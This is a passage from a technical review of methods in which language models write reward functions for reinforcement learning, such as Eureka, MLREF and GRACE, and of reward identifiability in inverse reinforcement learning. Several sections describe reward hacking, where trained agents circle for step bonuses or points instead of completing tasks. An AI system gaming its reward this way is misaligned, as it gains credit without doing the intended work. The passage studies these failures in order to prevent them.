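None of this reduces the number of training runs. MLREF's three searches, each with nine rounds of three versions, take 81 runs, while Eureka and RF-Agent each take 80 in the same tests. MLREF probably makes more queries than Eureka because it plans changes, writes modules and chooses weights in separate queries. If each revised version needs one new piece of code, three searches take about 300 queries.

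Any saving would have to come from better rewards for the same training. Liu and colleagues report a 25.2% improvement over the best competing method on the seven IsaacGym tasks and 6.6% on ten two-handed tasks. The 25.2% figure depends on the cabinet task, which distorts the average normalised score here as it did in the RF-Agent tests. The table below uses the sparse and human scores from those tests to recalculate the average without the cabinet task.

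| Average normalised score | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven IsaacGym tasks | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| Without the cabinet | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |

MLREF learned to open the cabinet almost perfectly, scoring 0.997 against 0.701 for RF-Agent. But on the other six tasks, Eureka did slightly better on average.

### Tuning each term separately

*Chain of Uncertain Rewards*, from April 2026, tries to spend effort only on the doubtful parts of a reward. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, has the model write several versions of each term and measures how similar they are, both as text and in meaning. The uncertainty of term i is

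$$U(R_i) = 1 - \max(S_{\text{text}}, S_{\text{semantic}}).$$

If the versions have a text similarity of 0.4 and a semantic similarity of 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the term needs little attention. Terms with high uncertainty go back to the model for refinement. A term can still be wrong when its versions agree, because a model can make the same mistake in every version.

Bayesian optimisation, which FLORA also uses, then tunes the numbers in each term. Mo found that about five trials were enough for most tasks. Tuning terms one at a time is simpler than tuning them together, but it can miss conflicts between them. For example, the best settings for speed may make a robot unstable.

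According to Mo, the uncertainty step reduced the number of training iterations by 20%. Bayesian optimisation converged 35% faster than having the language model choose the numbers, and it needed 25% less computation for similar results. All three comparisons are with variants of the same system, so they don't show how many fewer calls or training runs the system would need than Eureka.

### Costs that the totals leave out

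Papers often count calls as if every program worked. CARD counts three calls this way, but 57% of its programs for opening a cabinet drawer crashed. CARD replaces a faulty program by querying the model again, up to ten times. At that failure rate, three working programs would take about seven calls. Wang and colleagues tested diagnostic refinement with DeepSeek V4 Pro and had to reject 29 attempted revisions before they had valid code for every run. When they instead chose the best of three independent rewards for two running robots, validation failures left them with results for only nine of the 20 planned runs.

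Eureka's main results come from the best of five searches and MLREF's from the best of three, so matching the published performance requires running all of them. A user who runs only one should expect a weaker reward. Sun and colleagues' token count for Eureka covers only one search, so five would take about 3.3 million tokens.

The final policy can also need much more training than the candidates. In the MLREF tests, each candidate trained for 3,000 epochs, but five new policies then trained with the chosen reward for 20,000 epochs each. Those five runs took 100,000 epochs in total, compared with 243,000 for the entire search.

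The totals also leave out the work of developing the prompts and settings. Language to Rewards used only 2,311 tokens per task in the tests by Sun and colleagues, but a person first had to write its templates. Wang and colleagues eliminated errors in how the final code used the maze environment by describing every action, observation and data field in the prompt. MLREF has ten numerical settings just for merging, weighting and selecting modules, and testing a different value on a new robot could require another full search.

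## Why do generated rewards fail, and can feedback repair them?

Much of the work in these methods goes into replacing reward functions that run without errors but produce poor agents. Wang and colleagues studied what is wrong with such functions and whether a language model can correct them. They used 13 simulated tasks: nine MiniGrid mazes, two tasks where a robot arm reaches for a target, and the running tasks HalfCheetah and Hopper. In most of the tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the rewards. They trained the agents with PPO.

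In the mazes, a generated function adds bonuses and penalties to the environment's sparse reward. It can store information during an episode, such as whether the agent has already picked up the key, so that a bonus applies only once.

### How generated rewards go wrong

In the DoorKey maze, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), and failure earns 0. The true reward for an episode is therefore never more than 1.

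For the 8×8 version of this maze, one generated reward function added 0.02 for every step forward, so 300 such steps earn 6 from this term alone. Reaching the green square also ends the episode, so the agent loses the reward it could have earned from further steps. Discounting reduces the advantage of wandering but doesn't remove it. If γ is 0.99, as in these tests, and three of every four actions are steps forward, wandering for 300 actions has a discounted return of about 1.4. Reaching the green square after 30 actions has a return of about 1.1, including the reward for steps on the way. The trained agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes.

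Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. It is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing the task. Hand-written rewards have the same weakness. In 2016, an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game circled three targets for points instead of finishing the race.

Flooding can be harder to spot than in the case of a bonus for walking. Another DoorKey function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key while the door was still shut. After 25 steps, holding the key has earned as much as opening the door would, and opening the door stops the bonus. The generated functions lack the potential-based form that would guarantee the same best policy as the original reward, so they can create such incentives.

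A second kind of failure comes from misreading the environment's interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions from 0 to 6, with 0 for turning left, 1 for turning right and 2 for moving forward. A model that mistakes these numbers for compass directions might reward action 0 as a move upwards, and the agent would earn bonuses for spinning on the spot. Other generated reward functions referred to data fields that the environment doesn't document.

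Xie and colleagues found similar mistakes when they checked 200 Text2Reward functions by hand. Syntax and array-shape errors made up 30% of the faults, and most of the others involved attributes that GPT-4 had misused or invented. An invented attribute is easy to catch because it usually crashes the program, but a wrong action number produces no error message.

Reviewing the code before training can catch silent mistakes. In *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), a system for the game Minecraft, a second language model checks whether each function matches the idea behind it and accounts for the game's rules. If a function fails the review, the designer model revises it. A clearer prompt may make some of this review unnecessary, since Wang and colleagues eliminated interface errors from the final code by describing the environment fully.

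Finally, a bonus can be too small to affect what the agent learns. Wang and colleagues saw this less often, and it is hard to distinguish from PPO failing to learn from a sound reward.

### What refinement achieved

Diagnostic refinement checks the mean reward and success rate after each 500-episode trial for signs of these faults. If the mean reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns of reward hacking. If the mean reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. Haiku receives these warnings with the current code, the two measurements and a fixed list of common mistakes. This feedback is much less detailed than Eureka's component-by-component training summaries.

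The table shows success rates in percent for the first 11 tasks and returns for the last two. Most entries average ten runs, each with its own generated reward function. The refined results for the running tasks average six runs.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
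| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Reacher | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| FetchReach | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 |
| Hopper | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 |

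The large gains are on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key and open a door before it can finish. These steps are easy to name and reward. With a general exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, success on DoorKey-8×8 stayed below 1% at all three strengths that Wang and colleagues tried.

In LavaGap, where the agent must pass through a gap in a strip of lava, generated rewards made the agent perform worse, and refinement only partly reversed the decline. In FourRooms, even the hand-written reward did worse than no shaping. Some of the other mazes were too hard for PPO with any of the rewards.

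The function with the bonus for holding the key is an example of a successful repair. It reached 29% success in its trial. Haiku then removed the repeated bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further to the right, which raised success to 67%. Larger bonuses for the key and door, along with more exploration bonuses, raised it to 78%. The last revision removed the exploration bonuses and added a penalty for going 60 steps without progress. After full training with this version, the agent succeeded 99% of the time. However, full training lasts six times as long as a trial, so the last improvement may be due as much to the longer training as to the new code.

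Extra training does not explain the whole gain, though. When Wang and colleagues trained the one-shot agents for as many total episodes as refinement used, the success rate stayed at 58% on DoorKey-8×8 and rose to 55% on KeyCorridor.

### Bad functions and unlucky training

An agent can fail because the language model wrote a poor reward or because a training run went badly. Rewriting the reward directly addresses only the former. If f is the generated function and R is the performance of an agent trained on it, the total variance splits into two parts:

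$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = \mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid f]\big) + \mathbb{E}_f\big(\mathrm{Var}[R\mid f]\big).$$

The first part measures how much average performance differs between reward functions, and the second measures how much performance varies between training runs on the same function. To estimate both, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on each of the 25 combinations of five functions and five seeds (the starting points for the random numbers used in training). The remainder in the table includes cases where a function works with one seed but not another.

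| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

On DoorKey-8×8, the success rate depends almost entirely on which reward function the model writes. Training agents on one function with ten different seeds gave success rates with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while training them on ten functions with the same seed gave a standard deviation of 47.5 points. The one-shot average of 58.3% therefore mixes functions that nearly always work with functions that nearly always fail. The other estimates are much less certain, and for KeyCorridor the 95% interval for the function's share of the variance runs from 0% to 90%.

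On Hopper, longer training would probably have helped the agent more than a better reward. An agent trained on the standard reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 had a return of 882, far above any result in the table.

Results also vary widely between complete searches. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran Eureka and their own system, LEARN-Opt, ten times each on five robot tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. With both methods, the average final reward was worse than the simulator's default on every task, but the best of the ten usually beat it. On the ant, for example, the default reward gave a speed of 7.04, while LEARN-Opt's rewards averaged 5.30 and the best reached 8.07. The best reward was chosen by its test score, which makes it look somewhat better than it is.

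LEARN-Opt normally generates its own measures of success from the task description. When Cardenoso and Caarls supplied a human-defined measure instead, the ant's average speed rose to 7.01 and the standard deviation fell from 2.50 to 0.41. Results on the humanoid and cabinet tasks hardly improved. More reliable feedback can remove much of the variation on some tasks, but on others the model still doesn't find a good reward.

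### What causes the repair?

In the main comparison, Haiku had more information when it wrote the refined functions than when it wrote the one-shot functions. It received performance results for its earlier code, warnings about possible faults, and the list of common mistakes. Wang and colleagues removed some of this information to find out which parts mattered. Success rates are in percent.

| Information given for revisions | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
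|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Measurements and list of mistakes | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Measurements, list and warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |

When the feedback contained only the measurements and a request for improvement, KeyCorridor agents did no better than agents without shaping, so another attempt is not enough by itself. Adding the fixed list raised KeyCorridor performance by 59 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

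The warnings added another 10 and 16 points, but both gains could be due to chance. A single run accounts for almost all of the 10-point gain on DoorKey-8×8. It reached 1% without warnings and 100% with them, which raises the average of ten runs by 9.9 points.

The list contains quite specific help, including advice to track the agent's position and not to add bonuses for every step, and the fact that action 0 is a left turn. A person who had watched several of these functions fail could have written the same advice, so much of the repair seems to come from human knowledge of typical mistakes, and less from automatic diagnosis of a particular function.

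### False alarms

The reward-hacking rule can flag an agent that is making real progress. Suppose a reward function gives a one-time bonus of 0.5 for getting the key and another 0.5 for opening the door. An agent that has learned to open the door but rarely reaches the goal earns about 1 per episode with a success rate below 20%. This triggers the rule, although the agent has already learned most of the task. The language model may then remove bonuses that were helping the agent learn.

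When Wang and colleagues switched this rule off, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. They read this as a sign of false alarms, but the test used only three seeds per setting. In the same test, removing the rule that detects stalled learning lowered success from 71% to 18%. That rule needs more than 1,000 episodes of data and never applies in a 500-episode trial, so its removal cannot have caused the drop. The 29-point rise is therefore weak evidence of false alarms, since chance alone seems able to move the result by 53 points.

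The same problem affects the main KeyCorridor result. In five reruns at the standard settings, with at most five seeds each, average success was between 35% and 71%, well below the 86.7% from the ten-seed test. The DoorKey repair is much better established, because the corresponding DoorKey-8×8 reruns all reached at least 93%.

The running tasks provide clearer evidence of false alarms. They have no success test, so the recorded success rate is always zero, even when the mean reward is around 2,000. The program warned of reward hacking in every round, and Haiku repeatedly removed useful parts of the reward. HalfCheetah's return fell to 2,040, compared with 2,190 for the one-shot functions.

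Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether returns decline or stagnate during the trial. This stopped the false warnings, and HalfCheetah's return recovered to 2,215, the refined result in the main table. Correcting the warnings did not help on Hopper, where the return was 525 with the faulty warnings and 472 with the corrected ones.

### Better first attempts leave less to repair

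In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the model a complete description of the environment and advice on common mistakes before it wrote its first reward function. They trained agents on that function and on its refined version, using the same ten seeds, and repeated the test with two larger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | Task | First function | Refined | Difference |
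|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 | +15.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 | −5.6 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 | +8.8 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 | +15.2 |

The fuller prompt alone raised the scores of Haiku's first reward functions by about 21 points on both tasks, compared with the main results. DeepSeek's first reward functions for DoorKey-8×8 left almost no room for improvement.

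Wang and colleagues made six comparisons, which raised the odds that at least one would show a large difference by chance, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each. None of the six differences was statistically significant after the correction. This doesn't show that refinement has no effect, because the test had little power to detect one. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, for example, refinement helped in four runs and changed nothing in the other six. If improvement and decline were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight, so this result would not have met the usual threshold of one in 20 even without the correction.

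Generating several reward functions and keeping the best is a simple alternative to diagnosis. With the original prompt, choosing the best of three independently generated functions gave 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor.

Wang and colleagues also tested a small search with four candidates under the fuller prompt. Haiku wrote two functions, and each had a 375-episode trial. Haiku then wrote two revisions of the better one, guided only by the measurements, and the best of the four went on to full training. The search used as many model calls and episodes as the longest diagnostic refinement. It reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, versus 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnostic refinement. Neither difference is statistically clear, but the diagnostic warnings showed no advantage over a simple search.

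One likely reason is that the search can reject a bad revision. Diagnostic refinement always continues with the latest version, and its third revision goes into full training without a trial of its own, so a harmful last edit determines the final result. MLREF, by Liu and colleagues, avoids this because it can go back to its previous pool of modules.

Keeping the best candidate only helps if the trial can identify it. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by copying a partly trained agent, training each copy briefly on a different reward, and comparing how well the copies did the task. On the cabinet task, the rankings were unstable while the agent was weak. Early comparisons sometimes favoured a reward that gave generous credit for rough progress, but once the agent was more capable, a reward closer to the actual task consistently did better. A short trial can therefore reject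 a reward that would have been better later in training.

Such rewards can also work in sequence. With hand-built rewards, Wu and colleagues found that starting with the generous reward and then switching raised the final success rate from 2% to 16%. Doubling the length of the first stage reduced that rate to 9%. The best schedule also differed between sets of generated rewards, so a fixed switching point will not suit every set.

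### When demonstrations leave out the mistake

Rewards inferred from demonstrations can fail even when the model reads the environment correctly. In the BabyAI level OpenTwoDoors, Sapora and colleagues found that GRACE often generated a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. In SortColors, where the agent has to move two balls into the correct rooms, some rewards checked only that it had picked up and dropped both balls, not where it dropped them.

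These rewards fit the expert's recordings perfectly. The expert always opens the doors in the right order, so the recordings cannot show that the reverse order is wrong. The final state looks the same either way except for the agent's position, so the reward program has to remember which door opened first.

The remedy is a negative example that contains the mistake, such as a trajectory in which the agent opens the doors in the wrong order. Sapora and colleagues describe such errors as easy to fix, but somebody first has to notice that an example is missing. The negative trajectories in the held-out tests also come from an untrained agent, which would rarely open both doors or move both balls, so a program can have perfect accuracy on these tests and still encode the task incorrectly.

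Sapora and colleagues also suggest adding everything the learner does to the negative examples. This finds mistakes without anyone having to anticipate them, but it also labels the learner's successes as failures. The published results cannot show whether either remedy works for SortColors, because agents never solved that level even with the true reward.

Inferred programs can also contain assumptions that the recordings never test. GRACE's published reward for setting a phone timer looks for digits in the user's instruction and assumes one minute if it finds none. If the user asked for "half an hour", the program would give the full 100 points for a one-minute timer. Adding a recording with that instruction to the search could expose the error.

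### Images and long lists of numbers

Some inputs are difficult to handle in code. Sapora and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to go to a cat. A program can easily compare the robot's coordinates with the cat's, but rules that recognise a cat from the colours of individual pixels are much harder to write. Neural networks learn such patterns from examples, and they are often more robust to small changes in the surroundings. A program may stop working if, for example, an app update renames the button it looks for.

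Language models seem to struggle with long lists of numbers even without images, since GRACE did worse on the humanoid. More feedback of the same kind may not help, because each example adds hundreds of numbers to the prompt.

Sapora and colleagues propose letting the program call existing image-recognition models, or combining readable code with a small neural network for the part that is hard to program, but they tested neither idea. FLORA's reward code similarly relies on points tracked in camera images, so a tracking error can give the agent credit for progress it hasn't made.

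## Does a good policy show that the right reward was found?

A policy that performs well shows that its reward was good enough for the environment it trained in. It doesn't show that the reward matches what the expert wanted, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. The difference is harmless while the agent stays in that environment, but it can matter a great deal when somebody reuses the reward elsewhere, which is one of the main reasons for recovering a reward.

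### One behaviour, many rewards

In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy has the same return and is optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the general problem degeneracy and proposed choosing the reward that best separates the expert's policy from other policies. GRACE's fitness formula has a similar effect. In the two-state example given earlier, a zero reward would score −1.50, compared with −0.16 for the better candidate. But many different rewards still separate the expert's policy from the others.

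A corridor of three squares, A, B and C, shows why. A robot starts on A and has two actions. "Right" moves it one square towards C, and "left" moves it one square towards A. If it hits an end wall, it stays where it is. The episode never ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends on C. The table compares this reward with two others.

| Move | Button | True reward | Shaped reward | Button reward |
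|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Right | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B to C | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay on C | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C to B | Left | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B to A | Left | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Stay on A | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward is the true reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the same form that Zhang and colleagues use to reward progress, with Φ equal to 1 on B and 0 elsewhere. It gives nothing for reaching C from B. A robot that goes from A to B and back gains 0.9 and then loses 1 on the next step, which is worth 0.9 after discounting, so the detour earns nothing overall. The button reward gives 1 for every press of "right", whichever square the robot is on.

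The best policy under all three rewards is to always press "right", so no amount of watching a perfect expert would reveal which reward the expert was maximising.

Now suppose reversed wiring makes "right" move the robot left. An agent trained on the true reward or the shaped reward learns to press "left" and still reaches C. An agent trained on the button reward keeps pressing "right" and stays against the wall at A, earning a return of 10 under the button reward but 0 under the true reward.

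The shaped reward survives the change because adding a term of this form never changes which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) also proved that any other addition can change the best policy unless something more is known about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this second result still holds given certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment responds to actions.

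Rewards that depend only on where the robot arrives are safe against rewiring, but they can fail in other ways. Suppose a reward pays a, b and c for arriving on A, B and C. Pressing "right" forever is optimal whenever

$$c \ge b \quad\text{and}\quad a \le 0.1\,b + 0.9\,c .$$

The true reward (0, 0, 1) satisfies both conditions, and so does (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). If a builder adds two more squares like B to the middle of the corridor, the second reward gives a return of 4.0 for staying on A and only 3.9 for going to C, so the robot stays on A. Under the true reward, it would still go to C.

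### What demonstrations can settle

The rewards that satisfy these conditions form a feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal. IRL can't narrow this set without more information or an extra assumption. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how large this ambiguity is for different kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data.

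A perfect expert reveals only which actions are best, so any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best is undetectable. An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more. A common model of such an expert gives each action the probability

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta A_\star(s,a)\big),$$

where A⋆ is how much worse the action is than the best one (zero for the best, negative for the rest), and β is how reliably the expert avoids costly mistakes. On square B, pressing "right" is worth 10 in total under the true reward and pressing "left" is worth 8.1. With β at 1, the expert presses "right" 87% of the time. Under the button reward the gap is only 1, and the figure is 73%. A long enough recording would therefore rule out the button reward.

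It would not rule out the shaped reward, which also gives 87%. Skalse and colleagues prove that the behavior of this kind of expert leaves the reward ambiguous in two ways, through potential shaping and through a redistribution of reward among the possible next states that keeps each action's average the same. The proof assumes that the learner models the expert's mistakes correctly, but Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely fit such models exactly.

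The BabyAI demonstrations used for GRACE come from a program that solves the mazes optimally. They are easy to produce and free of noise, but in principle they are the least informative kind, because the program never makes mistakes, and how often an expert makes a mistake indicates how much that mistake reduces the reward.

The redistribution matters when a reward depends on the next state. If no move leads directly from A to C, a recovered reward can assign −50 to that move without contradicting any recording. If someone later opens a passage between the two squares, the agent will avoid it. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can give an action any average value in any state where that action has different effects in the new environment. GRACE's programs read one state at a time, which removes this ambiguity but leaves others, as the longer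 corridor shows.

#### Several imperfect experts

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study what can be learned when nobody performs the task optimally. Their method takes as input an upper limit ε, set separately for each demonstrator, on how far that demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. A reward stays in the feasible set only if every demonstrator is within their limit under that reward. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

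Kim and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees the set shrinks. Suppose earlier demonstrators have covered ten combinations of state and action, and a new demonstrator spends 30% of the time on other combinations. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is below 0.30 / 10, or 0.03, on a scale where the rewards for all combinations add up to 1.

The demonstrators don't need to be close to optimal. It is enough that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator would exceed their limit under that reward. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where their method's error can be made as small as desired, but a maximum-entropy method, the approach behind Masked IRL, remains wrong by a fixed amount.

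However, a constant reward always stays in the set, because every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues need further rules to choose a useful reward from those that remain. The guarantees also depend on the limits being correct, and a person who could state those limits accurately would already know a lot about the task.

#### More demonstrations

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. Going from five demonstrations to 20 should therefore cut the squared error to about a quarter and halve the error itself. They also show that, in the simplest setting, no method can do substantially better.

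This is the closest theory to methods such as ELEMENTAL, where a language model writes the features and IRL fits the weights. But its error formula counts mistakes only to the extent that they affect the expert's behaviour, so weights that the behaviour doesn't reveal can stay wrong. The bound also covers cases where no combination of the features fits the expert, but the weights then approach only the best fit those features allow. More demonstrations can't add a feature that the language model left out, such as the distance to the laptop.

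#### Demonstrations in different conditions

An expert who wants to reach C would press "left" in the rewired corridor, so a demonstration there would resolve the ambiguity. Earlier theory established that demonstrations under sufficiently different conditions can produce a reward that transfers. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing those conditions. The method first collects demonstrations in each available version of the environment, then repeatedly selects the version that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. The number of available versions doesn't affect how fast the error falls, and in experiments the method needed far fewer demonstrations.

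None of the GRACE tests varied a robot's body or physics in this way. When several rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, the language model's prior knowledge determines which one it writes. Given recordings of the corridor, a model would probably write "reach C" before "press right", because people more often set goals of the first kind. This is a sensible way to choose, but the choice comes from the model's training text rather than from the expert, so it will tend to be right for ordinary goals and wrong for unusual ones.

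### Four tests of a recovered reward

Researchers have four main ways to check a recovered reward. They can train an agent on it and measure the agent's true return, check whether it separates expert behaviour from other behaviour in new recordings, compare its values with those of the true reward, or train an agent on it in a changed environment. The corridor example shows how much the results of these checks can differ. The comparison with the true reward takes up two rows because there is more than one way to measure similarity.

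| Test | True reward | Shaped reward | Button reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return, original wiring | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Every expert move scores above every other move | No | No | Yes |
| Correlation with the true reward | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| EPIC distance from the true reward | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| True return, reversed wiring | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The first test, which is also the most common, can't distinguish the rewards at all. Chen and colleagues report their results under the heading of reward recovery, but they measure success in mazes and a simulated kitchen and, on the two harder tasks, whether the reward separates good trajectories from bad ones. GRACE's returns, which are mostly close to those of the true reward, are the same kind of evidence.

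A policy's return is more informative about a learned reward if the policy was trained from scratch on the finished reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) calls such a policy a "relearner" and distinguishes it from the policy that trains alongside the reward as it changes. Return from the latter is weaker evidence, a problem Zeng and colleagues warned of with their own method. A low return is ambiguous too, because PPO sometimes fails even with a perfect reward, as it did on SortColors.

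Only the button reward passes the second test. The true reward fails because it gives nothing for the move from A to B, the same as for moves an expert never makes. GRACE avoids this problem in BabyAI by counting only successful final states as expert behaviour. This approach doesn't help with mistakes that are missing from the recordings, and on OpenMatchingDoor a program with perfect held-out accuracy still trained a much weaker agent than the true reward did.

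#### Measuring similarity

An ordinary correlation measures whether two rewards are high and low on the same moves. The button reward scores well above the shaped one on this measure, even though the shaped reward transfers better. Doubling Φ on square B would make the shaped reward's correlation negative (−0.13) without changing the best policy in any corridor.

EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), corrects for this. It first replaces each reward with a standard version,

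$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where A, S and S′ are an action and two states drawn at random. If R contains a shaping term, the added terms cancel it exactly. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two standard versions:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposites. In that paper's experiments, rewards with a low distance trained good policies even in a maze that was not used in the comparison. Calculating the distance requires no policy training, and a rough estimate took 17 seconds.

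The result depends on which moves are included in the correlation. The table uses the six moves that the corridor allows. Including every combination of square, button and next square, even impossible ones such as a jump from A to C, raises the button reward's distance from 0.38 to 0.71. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for this sensitivity. In its tests, one learned reward trained policies about as well as the true reward did, yet EPIC assigned it a large distance from the true reward because it had odd values for moves that couldn't happen. The paper's measure, DARD, takes the environment's dynamics into account.

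STARC is a family of distances tied to one environment. As *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains, the standard version replaces each reward with the smallest equivalent one, divides it by its length, and takes half the distance between the results. A value near 0 means that the two rewards rank policies in nearly the same order, and a value near 1 means nearly the opposite order. (The paper puts unrelated rewards at about 0.5, although its formula gives 0.71 for two rewards at right angles.)

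Requiring two rewards to rank all policies alike is stricter than requiring them to agree on the best one. In the original corridor, a robot that shuttles between A and B earns 5.3 under the button reward and nothing under the true reward. An agent that stopped training too early could settle on such a policy, so the order matters in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret, meaning that optimising one reward never loses much under the other. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that EPIC provides only the upper limit on that loss. A STARC distance of zero does not show whether the rewards would agree in a rewired corridor, because the measure assumes the original wiring.

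Research on reward code does not seem to have adopted either measure. The nearest case is *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where the reward is a score from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text, rather than a program. Because the true reward there depends only on whether the agent has reached a goal state, EPIC reduces to the correlation between CLIP's score and a yes-or-no label, which is easy to calculate.

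The same shortcut would work for GRACE's BabyAI programs, but it would add little to the accuracy test because the programs give 100 for success and at most 1 for anything else. EPIC would be more useful on the MuJoCo robots, whose true reward is a published formula. Scores from other fields suggest even a good result might look modest. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports the lowest EPIC distances among four methods on four Meta-World tasks, between 0.47 and 0.54, which correspond to correlations of only 0.42 to 0.56 by the formula above.

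#### What Eureka's correlations mean

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with the human-written ones on the IsaacGym tasks. Most correlated only weakly with the human rewards but trained better agents, and a few correlated negatively but did much better. The average correlation was lower on harder tasks, which they attribute to human rewards being further from optimal on those tasks. They conclude that Eureka can find reward design principles that run counter to human intuition.

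The finding is good evidence that a reward can work without resembling an expert's, but weaker evidence that Eureka found new principles. Shaping alone can produce a weak or negative correlation between two rewards with the same goal, as in the corridor example. Comparing the rewards by EPIC distance would have removed the effect of shaping. The human reward is also an attempt to shape the task score, and sometimes a poor one, as with the kettle and bucket, so a reward that differs from it could be closer to the true reward or further away.

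ELEMENTAL's comparison used the true reward instead, and Eureka's ball-balancing reward was negatively correlated with it too, with almost no loss in performance. This isn't a failure in reward design, where the aim is a good policy, but it would be in a method that claims to recover an expert's reward.

#### Changing the environment

The last test separates the button reward from the others most clearly, but only because it happened to change something that distinguishes them. Painting the corridor blue would not have separated them. A reward can pass every test that a researcher thinks of and still fail under a change that nobody tried.

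Sapora and colleagues chose AIRL's formula for GRACE's fitness to get transferable rewards, but they evaluated each MuJoCo reward on the robot it came from. The BabyAI mazes do vary in layout, which tests whether a program relies on memorised positions. In a more demanding test, a real arm trained with FLORA's box-opening reward opened two boxes that were not in the demonstrations. Repeating GRACE's robot tests with a heavier leg or a slippery floor would require more training but no new demonstrations.

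### Can a person check the code instead?

Sapora and colleagues argue that reward code is inherently interpretable and verifiable. If so, a reader might spot a wrong reward without any of these tests. For example, the button reward would be a single line of code that checks which button the robot pressed, and anyone who knew that the goal was to reach C would reject it immediately.

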